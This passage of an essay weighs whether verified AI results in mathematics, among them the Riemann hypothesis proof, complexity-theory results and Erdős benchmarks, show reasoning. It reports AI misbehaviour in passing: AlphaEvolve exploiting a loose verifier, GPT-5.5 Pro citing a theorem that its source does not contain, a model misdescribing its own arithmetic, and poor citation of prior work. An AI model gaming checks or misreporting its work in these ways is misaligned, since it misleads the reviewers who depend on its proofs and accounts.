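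A second possible source is a more recent draft on related questions by Alexander Borisov, Ofer Gabber and Adrian Vasiu, one version of which is dated January 2025. After Alpöge's announcement, Vasiu objected that an AI-generated paper on the counterexample had borrowed the draft's notation and ideas. In the finished paper, *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem*, Vasiu (2026) suggested that the draft had become part of AI models' training data. The three released the January 2025 version publicly only after the announcement, so it would have had to reach the training data some other way. Alpöge said in September that they deserved credit to the extent that it was plausible that their draft had led to the result in this way.

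### A structural idea

Fable may instead have found the structure first, by working from the roots of cubics or from tangent lines, and then written out the map. The finished map fits this account and the others equally well, so it can't show which route Fable took. Van den Essen reached the same formulas without mentioning cubics with three roots or tangents.

The accounts can also be combined. A model might recall Vitushkin's example, identify three-to-one maps as more promising, and then use a program to search a small family of them. We would then need to determine how much of the difficulty was removed by memory, by the idea and by the search.

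### What would decide between the accounts

Anthropic had published no reasoning from Fable, so the forum user SonOfLilit tried to reconstruct some in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*. SonOfLilit gave the map to one copy of Fable and had it write hints that did not reveal the answer. A second copy, which had not been shown the map, tried to find a counterexample from the hints. The first copy added help when the second failed and removed some when it succeeded too easily.

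The second copy eventually succeeded, but the hints were to work in three dimensions, look for a three-to-one map, and build it from two steps with determinants x and c/x, where c is a constant. Those are the two steps used above to check that the determinant is −2. The experiment shows that Fable can complete the construction from a detailed plan, but it provides no evidence about whether Fable could have produced the plan.

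The original prompt and a full log would be much more informative. If the prompt mentioned Vitushkin's example or three-to-one maps, people supplied part of the idea. If Fable ran programs that tested thousands of families before one worked, much of the result came from search. If Fable wrote down the factorisation of cubics before any explicit map, that would be evidence for the structural account.

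A log of programs would be stronger evidence than the model's own description of its thinking, because such descriptions can be wrong. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's research. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. The researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of the last digit.

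Researchers could separate the accounts further by giving Fable the bare question many times, without web access, and recording how often it finds a counterexample. Comparing runs with and without code execution would show how much it relies on large computations. Even these runs would be easier than the original task if the prompt revealed that a counterexample exists or that three variables are enough.

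Testing for the influence of Vitushkin's work is harder, because it would require training a comparable model without his papers and everything that describes them. Any such experiment also needs a model whose training data ends before 19 July 2026, since a later one may reproduce the map from its training data.

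## Does a verified answer show reasoning? The argument and its premises

A complete log would show how Fable found the Jacobian counterexample, but people might still disagree about whether the model had reasoned, because they use "reasoning" in different ways. It can mean a valid process, in which each step follows from earlier ones. It can mean having a new idea, which then appears in the answer. Or it can mean an ability that transfers from one problem to others unlike it.

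A system can have one of these without the others. EQP derived every equation in its Robbins proof by a valid step, but it could only rewrite equations. AlphaEvolve found new objects largely through trial and error. A student who solves a textbook exercise correctly follows a valid process without having a new idea.

Lean's check shows that a finished proof is a chain of valid steps. It doesn't show that the model found the proof by taking those steps, since the file leaves out every failed attempt. It also doesn't verify an explanation published with the proof. OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. A paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, described in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), showed that the result's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof.

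Someone has to search the literature to find out whether an idea is new. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, mentions Erdős problem #397, one of the supposedly open problems that AI systems solved around January 2026. It turned out to be from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. A single answer provides very little evidence of transfer, because that evidence has to come from other problems.

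### The sceptical argument

The usual argument against seeing reasoning in a verified answer runs as follows:

1. The answer was cheap to check.
2. With enough tries, a search without any understanding would have found it.
3. So the result is no evidence of reasoning.

The first premise is true of packings, matrices, and proofs written in Lean. But an easy check doesn't show how hard the answer was to find, as the Jacobian counterexample illustrates.

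The second premise depends on what "enough" means. If the number of tries is unlimited, the premise holds for every theorem with a formal proof, because a program that lists all possible proofs would eventually reach a proof of that theorem. The argument would then count equally against any mathematician who proved such a theorem. For the argument to apply to a particular result, "enough" must mean a number of tries that the system could actually have made. The premise may then be false, because choosing among a billion samples can supply only about 30 bits of information.

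A sceptic can fairly answer that a search supplies many more bits if a score lets it keep each small improvement. The size of the whole space is therefore not enough to refute the premise. It also matters whether the search could work in steps and whether people had already reduced the space by how they formulated the problem. For the Jacobian counterexample, the choice of formulation could reduce 360 unknown coefficients to 26.

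Liu places AlphaEvolve and the early Lean provers between brute force and the newest systems. Both searched a narrow space that people had fixed in advance, but Liu calls their learned guidance "a form of intuition" because it made some searches feasible that brute force could not finish. Liu thinks more recent results differ in nature, but accepts that the line between clever search and intelligence is debatable.

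### Kambhampati's account

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a more careful sceptic, argues that language models approximately retrieve and recombine what they have learned, and cannot reliably check their own work. In the setup he and his colleagues call LLM-Modulo, a model proposes a plan, external verifiers test it, and their feedback goes into the next prompt. The model is a useful source of ideas, but only the verifiers guarantee that the final plan works.

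Part of his evidence came from puzzles about stacking blocks. When the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words, the models of the time did far worse, although the logic of the puzzles was unchanged. This was good evidence against transfer and suggested that the models relied on familiar wording. Later models did much better on the renamed puzzles, so the weakness was not permanent.

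Kambhampati is right that the guarantee of correctness comes from the verifier. But an idea generator can contribute most of the information needed to find an answer, as in the earlier example, where it supplied 87 of the 100 bits. Calling the model an idea generator does not explain how it produced such good ideas.

His account also changes what a sceptic has to show, because the alternative to reasoning is now approximate recall of related work, followed by checking, rather than blind search. Blind search fails on any large space, but recall with checking can succeed on some problems with large spaces.

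### How much more probable is the result if the system reasons?

The step from the premises to the conclusion has a gap of its own. A result can be evidence of reasoning even if a search could have produced it, just as a wet street is evidence of rain even though a burst pipe could also have wet it. What matters is the likelihood ratio:

P(result | the system reasons) / P(result | it does not).

Multiplying the prior odds that the system reasons by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

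In an easy case with made-up numbers, the answer is a row of 30 plus and minus signs, and 1,000 of the roughly 1.07 billion possible rows pass the check. A program that tests 10 million random rows can expect about nine successes and has a 99.99% chance of at least one. If a system that reasons would succeed 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio of reasoning to random search is 0.99. The sceptical conclusion is correct here, since a success gives no reason to believe that the system reasons.

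In a hard case, the row has 100 signs and only one of the 1.27 × 10³⁰ possibilities passes. The check gives only a yes or no, so the search can't approach the answer in steps. A trillion random tests would find it with probability about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹. If a system that reasons would solve the problem 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio favoring reasoning over random search is about 10¹⁶, which would outweigh almost any prior doubt.

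But that ratio compares reasoning only with blind search. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model recalls the answer from an obscure paper. The probability of the result without reasoning is then about 1 in 1,000, and the ratio falls from 10¹⁶ to 10. Someone who initially gave reasoning a 20% chance should now give it about 71%. If investigators then searched the training data and reduced the chance of recall to 1 in 1,000,000, the ratio would rise to 10,000.

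The most probable alternative explanation therefore limits how strong the evidence is, and that explanation is rarely blind search. For a famous problem, the serious alternatives are that the model adapted something it had read, a program it wrote did the searching, or a person supplied the decisive idea. A huge number of possible candidates, such as the 10⁵⁰³ maps in the Jacobian case, is not evidence against any of these.

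The number of problems tried also matters. Liu reports that OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems for its large release in October 2026. A system without reasoning that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each problem would be expected to solve four of them, and anyone shown only those four might be impressed. A system with a 1 in 100 chance would be expected to solve 40. Since either system could produce a success, a reader would need to know how many problems each solved to tell them apart.

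### What unsolved problems rule out

Unlike the sceptics, Wang and colleagues conclude that a correct solution to one of HorizonMath's unsolved problems would signal "genuine reasoning ability and autonomous discovery". They argue that such a solution can't be in any training data.

This addresses the possibility that the model recalled a complete answer, though a problem listed as open may already have a published solution, as Erdős problem #397 did. It doesn't address other alternatives, such as search. GPT-5.4 Pro's record on the Kakeya needle problem came from local search, so only the model's choice of which triangles to move together might show reasoning.

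Others reply to the sceptics that human mathematicians also guess and check. They try small cases, test conjectures on examples and throw away most of what they write, and nobody concludes that they don't reason. This is a good answer to the claim that guessing and reasoning are incompatible, but it doesn't show that a particular system reasons, since a program that draws numbers at random also guesses and checks.

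A mathematician who tested one candidate a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would test 4.8 million in a 40-year career. Selecting from that many candidates provides about 22 bits, compared with about 30 for a model that produces a billion samples. On a problem with 100 bits of difficulty and no partial credit, both would need to get most of those bits from somewhere other than selection. People get them from training, from other people's work and from their own thinking, and these sources are difficult to separate in a person too.

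A machine has a larger advantage when it can write a fast program to check candidates. A run that tests 10¹⁵ candidates is worth about 50 bits. This advantage is greatest on problems whose candidates are finite objects, so other kinds of results test the sceptical argument better.

### The unit distance disproof

Four results from 2026 needed general proofs. The earliest is the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May.

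A square grid shows why the problem involves number theory. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Counting different orders and signs, this gives most points in a large grid 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives nearly 8n pairs at distance 1 among n points. Numbers with more representations as sums of two squares give more pairs, but the number of pairs per point still grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that the number of pairs would be at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows.

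An internal OpenAI model disproved this. Its construction gives more than n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large n. Liu says the construction uses number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions, and an argument based on work by Golod and Shafarevich for showing that certain infinite families of these fields exist. Nine mathematicians verified the disproof and wrote an explanation of it. According to Liu, many mathematicians think the novelty of the method makes the result worthy of a top journal.

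This is strong evidence that the product contains a new idea. The tools were already known, but people had worked on the problem for 80 years without combining them in this way. A search through finite point sets could not have produced the result.

Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. A second success makes luck a less likely explanation. It would be stronger evidence if Mythos had found its disproof before the first one became public, since a solver who knows that a conjecture is false knows to look for a disproof rather than a proof.

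### Two results in complexity theory

In October, AI settled two central questions about which problems computers can solve efficiently. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. In one form, it concerns lists of equations such as

x − y = 2 (mod k),

each with two unknowns and arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by k. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because guessing one unknown fixes every other unknown connected to it. The conjecture says that the problem becomes very hard once a few equations must fail. For any small ε and a large enough k, it is NP-hard to tell lists in which at least a share 1 − ε of the equations can hold from lists in which at most a share ε can.

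A proof needs a reduction, a procedure that turns every instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard into a list of such equations. Trying the procedure on examples can't establish that it always works. One of the theorem's many consequences concerns dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. A standard algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number of links, and guaranteeing a larger share is now known to be NP-hard.

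OpenAI released the proof on 6 October with a version in Lean. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. She knows what people had tried, and her judgement is about the proof itself. Torres notes that most of the results OpenAI released that month came from a single prompt, but this doesn't establish how much people contributed to this proof.

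The other result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The problem 3-SAT asks whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but they still took exponential time, and the hypothesis was that every method must. The refutation is an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. This leaves the P versus NP question open.

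A computer can run an algorithm, but timing it on examples shows only how it behaves on those examples. The refutation therefore needed a proof about every list of conditions of every size. OpenAI released a proof on 26 October, and Lean checked it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Anthropic also announced a refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model can't have copied the released proof. If Anthropic's account is complete, no person supplied the main idea either. The remaining alternative is that the model adapted earlier work, but experts had read that work for decades without finding such an algorithm.

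### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is the most famous of these results and has the best-documented human contribution.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. They all concern how evenly the primes are spread. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and let

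G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over all n up to y and γ is about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of a constant. Each zero of the zeta function with real part β adds a wave to G whose height grows like y^β, so a zero to the right of the critical line would eventually make waves much higher than √y.

The hard part of the proof shows that certain positively weighted combinations of sums like G stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. The next part shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would break this bound, because the positive weights keep the zero's contributions from cancelling. Zeros off the line come in pairs on opposite sides of it, so ruling out zeros on the right also rules them out on the left.

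The bound in the hard part comes from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about curves over finite fields, where an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis was already a theorem. To show that a curve has few points, Stepanov built a function of degree D that vanishes m times at each point. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so the curve has at most D/m points. The argument does not carry over directly to whole numbers, because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivative.

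Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they overcame this. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. There they considered using chains of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros. A theta lift is an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or 1,000 links for X = 1,000,000. Alpöge describes tens of such surprises and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

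The check was unusually thorough. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the statement already in Lean's library, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without finding an error.

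The original proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Even this shorter proof is far too long to find by sampling whole proofs. If a model had a 99.9% chance of getting each line right, independently of the others, it would get all 76,000 right about once in 10³³ attempts.

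That calculation proves less than it seems to, because Lean can check each lemma separately and the model can repair errors one at a time. Trial and error can therefore explain much of a proof's length, but it can't so easily explain the plan, because Lean doesn't measure how promising a plan is. Most of the evidence of reasoning is in choices such as the chain of √X theta lifts, and Alpöge's account is the main source for who made them.

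Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, writes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that Alpöge guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. The first claim agrees with Alpöge's account. The second is a guess about how an unguided attempt would turn out, and Marcus cites none that failed. By contrast, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, treats the proof as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. One joint result can't establish that AI needed the guidance or that it has overtaken humans.

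The serious alternative to Claude having done the reasoning is that Alpöge did it. The proof's fame is equally likely under either explanation, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which few people outside computer science had heard of, is therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone.

The Riemann proof has a different advantage as evidence, because people had named the hypothesis as a test long in advance, so nobody picked it afterwards from a list of successes. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as saying that one could suspect earlier successes were famous problems that happened to be easy for AI.

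It was one of several such results. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier proof by an unreleased Claude model that more than two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. An AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance away from the line where the real part is 1, followed in October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

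Together, the four results make the sceptical argument very hard to sustain as a general claim. They required new constructions, several of which experts have examined, and no plausible number of blind tries would have produced them. They are weaker evidence of how the models found those constructions, because the companies have not published full records of the work. The results suggest that ability transfers between fields, since they cover geometry, complexity theory and number theory, but this evidence is limited because they come from several models and the companies chose which results to announce.

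### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement opposing AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. The statement came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026) notes that the medallists don't dispute models' ability to solve major problems now. They say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

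This objection is separate from the sceptical argument. The medallists could be right about the purpose of mathematics even if AI systems reason in every sense of the word, and a sceptic about AI reasoning could still think that solving problems is all that matters.

Likelihood ratios help explain why a proof used to be a good proxy for human understanding. A person who proved a famous theorem almost always understood something new, because there was hardly any other way to find such a proof. A company can now obtain one before anyone understands it, so the same proof is much weaker evidence of understanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit comparable to what new proofs have traditionally earned.

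In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss whether AI will "solve" mathematics as it is said to have solved chess and Go. Liu thinks the comparison with chess suits mathematics competitions, which have a fixed syllabus and problems known to have solutions. Research has no fixed set of moves, and it includes choosing questions and explaining answers.

A proof can be verified before mathematicians understand it well, as the Riemann proof was. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it as the least "digested" of three results announced the same day. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide of 22 November reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them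 outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves the main arithmetic bound unproved. Rubinstein wrote the guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, so AI systems are already helping to explain the proof too.

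## Telling a search result from general mathematical ability

AI companies decide which of their results to announce and how much of the work to show. In the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) objects that most public evidence about AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions, and that "successes are announced and failures are not". Readers also seldom learn how many attempts a system made, how much computing it used, how much people helped, or how much of the answer was already in the literature.

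Adamczewski and Bloom group these complaints into four shortcomings: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance and overlap with earlier work. As a fifth, they add that different models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody can tell which model is better or when AI first became able to solve them.

### What announcements leave out

OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026 after trying about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. The two sets of problems differed, which may explain the gap, but a success rate means little unless we know how the problems were chosen.

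Leech and colleagues also estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, including the failures makes the cost per result about eleven times higher.

Human guidance is harder to measure. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 results. Earlier, in February 2026, it submitted answers to the first round of First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that the process was not a controlled evaluation. A person who picks the best attempt does part of the verification, and the final answer doesn't show how much that helped.

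### Seven hundred open Erdős problems

Google DeepMind published a much fuller record of one project. In December 2025 it ran Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what became of the answers:

| Stage | Number |
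|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

Aletheia used a language model to check its answers, and of the 200 answers that received a clear grade, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid proofs of something Erdős had not meant to ask, often something trivial. Nine of the remaining 13 were already in the literature.

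That leaves four new answers from 700 problems, or 0.6%. Announcing only those four would have been accurate, but readers would not have learned the failure rate. Feng and colleagues think none of the four would be worth a research paper by itself. One follows immediately from published results, and two settle only part of a problem.

They had at one point counted nine new answers. The number fell as they and outside experts found earlier solutions. Searching for these took more effort than checking the proofs. OpenAI had the same problem in October 2025, when one of its vice presidents claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

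Erdős problem #397 is a clear case of an old answer that looked new. It concerns the central binomial coefficients B(m) = (2m)!/(m!)², which begin 2, 6, 20, 70. The question is whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of these numbers to be equal when all the numbers involved are different. Aletheia found infinitely many, because for every k from 3 up,

B(k) × B(2k − 2) × B(8k² − 8k + 2) = B(k − 1) × B(2k) × B(8k² − 8k + 1).

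For k = 3, this gives B(3) × B(4) × B(50) = B(2) × B(6) × B(49). The first two factors multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right. B(m) is 2(2m − 1)/m times B(m − 1), so B(50) is 3.96 times B(49), and 1,400 × 3.96 is exactly 5,544.

GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same solution with the help of Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs. The problem then turned out to be essentially the same as one from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. A commenter on an olympiad forum had called that problem "too easy". Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had looked up the solution. But Aletheia may have seen the solution in training, so we can't tell from its success whether it worked out the answer or remembered it.

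An answer that isn't new can still be evidence of ability. For one part of problem #935, Aletheia used the same construction that Wouter van Doorn had posted in a comment on a related problem's page on 20 November 2025. The model's training data ended before that date, and the logs show that Aletheia never opened the page, so it can't have copied the comment. But the construction needs only standard ideas, and Feng and colleagues describe the argument as a graduate exercise.

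### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI announced *FrontierMath Erdős* on 1 September 2026. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures in advance from 652 open problems on the website. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. One is the question about equal distances in convex polygons, on which AlphaEvolve had exploited a loose verifier.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The model had to work alone to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. It had algebra software and 476,000 mathematics papers but no internet access. An attempt succeeded if it passed Comparator, a program that checks a submission against a trusted copy of the statement.

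A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, resolved none. In Adamczewski's earlier test on little-studied conjectures about integer sequences, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% with a smaller budget. Both tests used Lean, so most of the difference probably comes from the problems. Epoch AI's research listing, *AI in math*, showed no score for a later model as of late November 2026.

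Adamczewski and Bloom then ran GPT-6 Astra on the same conjectures again, with varying settings and often larger budgets. Counting all its attempts, it resolved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
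| #571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On 56 other conjectures, 172 completed attempts produced no solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per resolved conjecture.

### Luck and ability in repeated attempts

Problem #74 is about colouring infinite networks so that linked points have different colours. In these networks, any n points need only two colours after at most f(n) of the links among them are removed. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grew. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours always suffice if f(n) grows slowly enough.

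The claim covers every network that meets the condition, so no program could confirm it by examining an example. The proof removes a few links at a time, starting with those that close short loops of odd length, until two colours are enough. It then restores the links in stages and uses the third colour where two no longer work.

The model succeeded in all six attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt were 1 in 10, six successes in a row would happen one time in a million. The table includes a problem only if the model solved it at least once, so leaving out one success is fairer. Five successes in five attempts still suggest a chance above about 55%, since a lower chance would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

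Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. If the model had been repeating one remembered proof, we would expect much the same argument each time. The variety is therefore evidence against both recall and a single lucky idea.

The four proofs for #126 also seem to contain three distinct arguments. The problem is to find how few primes can divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Turán had shown that the number is at least a constant times log n. The model's three arguments gave the much stronger bounds n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), again up to constants. By contrast, its two disproofs of #1, a question about sets whose subsets all have different sums, appear to be essentially the same.

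Problem #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, shows a different pattern. The model solved it in one of three attempts, which is consistent with almost any chance of success between 1% and 90%. Adding the attempts on #548 and #571 to the 172 failures gives two successes in 178 attempts, about what we would expect if every attempt had a 1 in 90 chance of success. If someone repeated the experiment, the model might fail on #548 and solve a different problem.

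Luck of this kind doesn't mean the proof came from blind search. Picking the one success out of three attempts supplies only 1.6 bits of information, and picking one out of 178 supplies about 7.5. The rest of the information needed for the proof had to come from the 20 hours of work within the successful attempt, during which the model could test its steps in Lean.

The proof of #548 is also surprisingly short. The conjecture is that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network with no loops. For k = 3, the only tree is a chain of three points, and the conjecture holds because more than n/2 links among n points force two links to share a point.

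We can prove the general statement by listing the network's points in every possible order and, for each order, counting the links from the first point. With n points and m links, the counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!, because each link has two ends and each end comes first in (n − 1)! orders. By induction, if the network lacks some tree with k points, the total can't exceed (k − 2)n!. Dividing the total and this bound by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more links must contain every tree with k points.

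The failures are weak evidence about any single conjecture. Each of the 56 unsolved ones had about three attempts, and a problem with a 1 in 3 chance of being solved on each attempt stays unsolved after three attempts 30% of the time. Three of the solved problems had results roughly consistent with a chance in that range, which suggests that perhaps one or two similar problems remain among the 56. For most of the rest, the chance was probably much lower at these budgets.

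These results also come from a narrow part of mathematics. Bloom says the selection leans heavily towards topics he and Erdős favoured, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets.

### First Proof: research problems without an automatic check

First Proof covers more fields and asks for proofs in ordinary language. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes its second round, which had ten problems from fields such as computability theory, metric geometry and random processes. The mathematicians who contributed the problems had already solved them, in at most eight pages each, but had not put the solutions online. The organisers dropped two other problems after trial runs with AI models turned up published results from which the answers followed almost immediately.

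The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with one attempt per problem, a limit of 24 hours and no human help. Expert referees then graded the anonymous proofs, usually two or three per proof. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system, but no system solved all seven. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes one of the four systems, an agent that coordinates several models. It solved six problems and gave no answer to another because of a technical fault. GPT-5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem, solved four of the nine problems that ProofCouncil attempted. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem and GPT-5.5 Pro about $12.

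The referees caught faults that a pass or fail mark would not show. The systems tended to explain routine steps in detail and say too little about the hardest ones. On the metric geometry problem, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Lean would have rejected this proof, but because it was written in prose, it took an expert to notice the false citation.

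Passing proofs also varied in originality. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof of a similar result that the problem's contributor had published, and two of them did not cite the paper. On a problem about random processes, one system found a correct proof using a new approach that impressed the referees. Both kinds of proof count equally towards the seven.

Grading prose is partly subjective. When five mathematicians marked one of Aletheia's answers, four accepted it and one rejected it because of a step that the model had called standard. They still disagreed after discussing it, so Feng and colleagues used a different answer from a later run.

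First Proof (2026) released the results of a third round on 14 October. This time a wrong answer could score below zero, so a system could do better by not answering. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36 in total, and ProofCouncil, now using Astra among other models, solved nine for $1,888. Each problem received at least one correct solution. But only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

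Of the other three systems, MerLean solved four problems, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege declined to answer five problems, so its score partly reflects caution. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) records, yet it did worse than Astra alone, so a more elaborate system around a model doesn't always help.

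GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the First Proof problems without an automatic check, while its pre-release version solved only 3% of the *FrontierMath Erdős* conjectures with one. The First Proof problems were easier in one important way, because a person had already found a proof of at most 12 pages for each. But since the model had no outside program to confirm its proofs, its First Proof score is better evidence of general mathematical ability than any number of improved packings would be.

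### Seven tests for a new result

Jiang and colleagues list six kinds of evidence for judging AI's contributions to mathematics, including whether the formal statement matches the intended problem and what outside experts think of the result. The following tests are narrower and help distinguish a search result from evidence of general ability.

1. How many attempts did the system make, and what did they cost in total? The count should include failures on other problems. The cheapest disproof of #74 cost $47, but that is the price of solving a problem already known to be within the model's reach. Finding out which problems were within reach cost far more.

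2. Could blind search have done as well with the same budget? Suppose processor time costs five cents an hour and each processor checks a million candidates a second. Then $300 pays for about 2 × 10¹³ checks, or 44 bits of selection. If random candidates pass more often than that, or if a score lets the search improve step by step, a success is weak evidence of reasoning. Simple baselines that use the same language model can then show whether a more elaborate search method helped.

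3. How well does the system do without the verifier? One way to find out is to ask for a single final answer and have someone else grade it, as First Proof does. A large drop shows that the system depends on the verifier, but not that it can't reason, since mathematicians also rely on checks.

4. Does it succeed again? Jiang and colleagues distinguish rebuilding a formal proof from rerunning the process that produced it. Running Lean again on the same file confirms that the proof is correct. Only a new attempt from the original prompt gives information about luck, and a different argument on the second attempt is stronger evidence than a copy of the first.

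5. Can the same system solve problems that have no cheap check? This is the most direct test of general ability. It needs a set of problems chosen in advance, because a company can otherwise pick the cases where the system did well.

6. What was already in the literature? An expert should look for earlier solutions under other names and in other fields, and compare their dates with the end of the model's training data. Finding nothing isn't conclusive, as the falling count of Aletheia's new answers shows.

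7. Does the argument explain the result or generalise? A list of numbers that improves a bound in the sixth decimal place rarely helps with another problem. The counting proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture covers every tree at once, and a reader can see why it works. But people may have supplied the explanation afterwards, in which case it isn't evidence about the system.

### Four results compared

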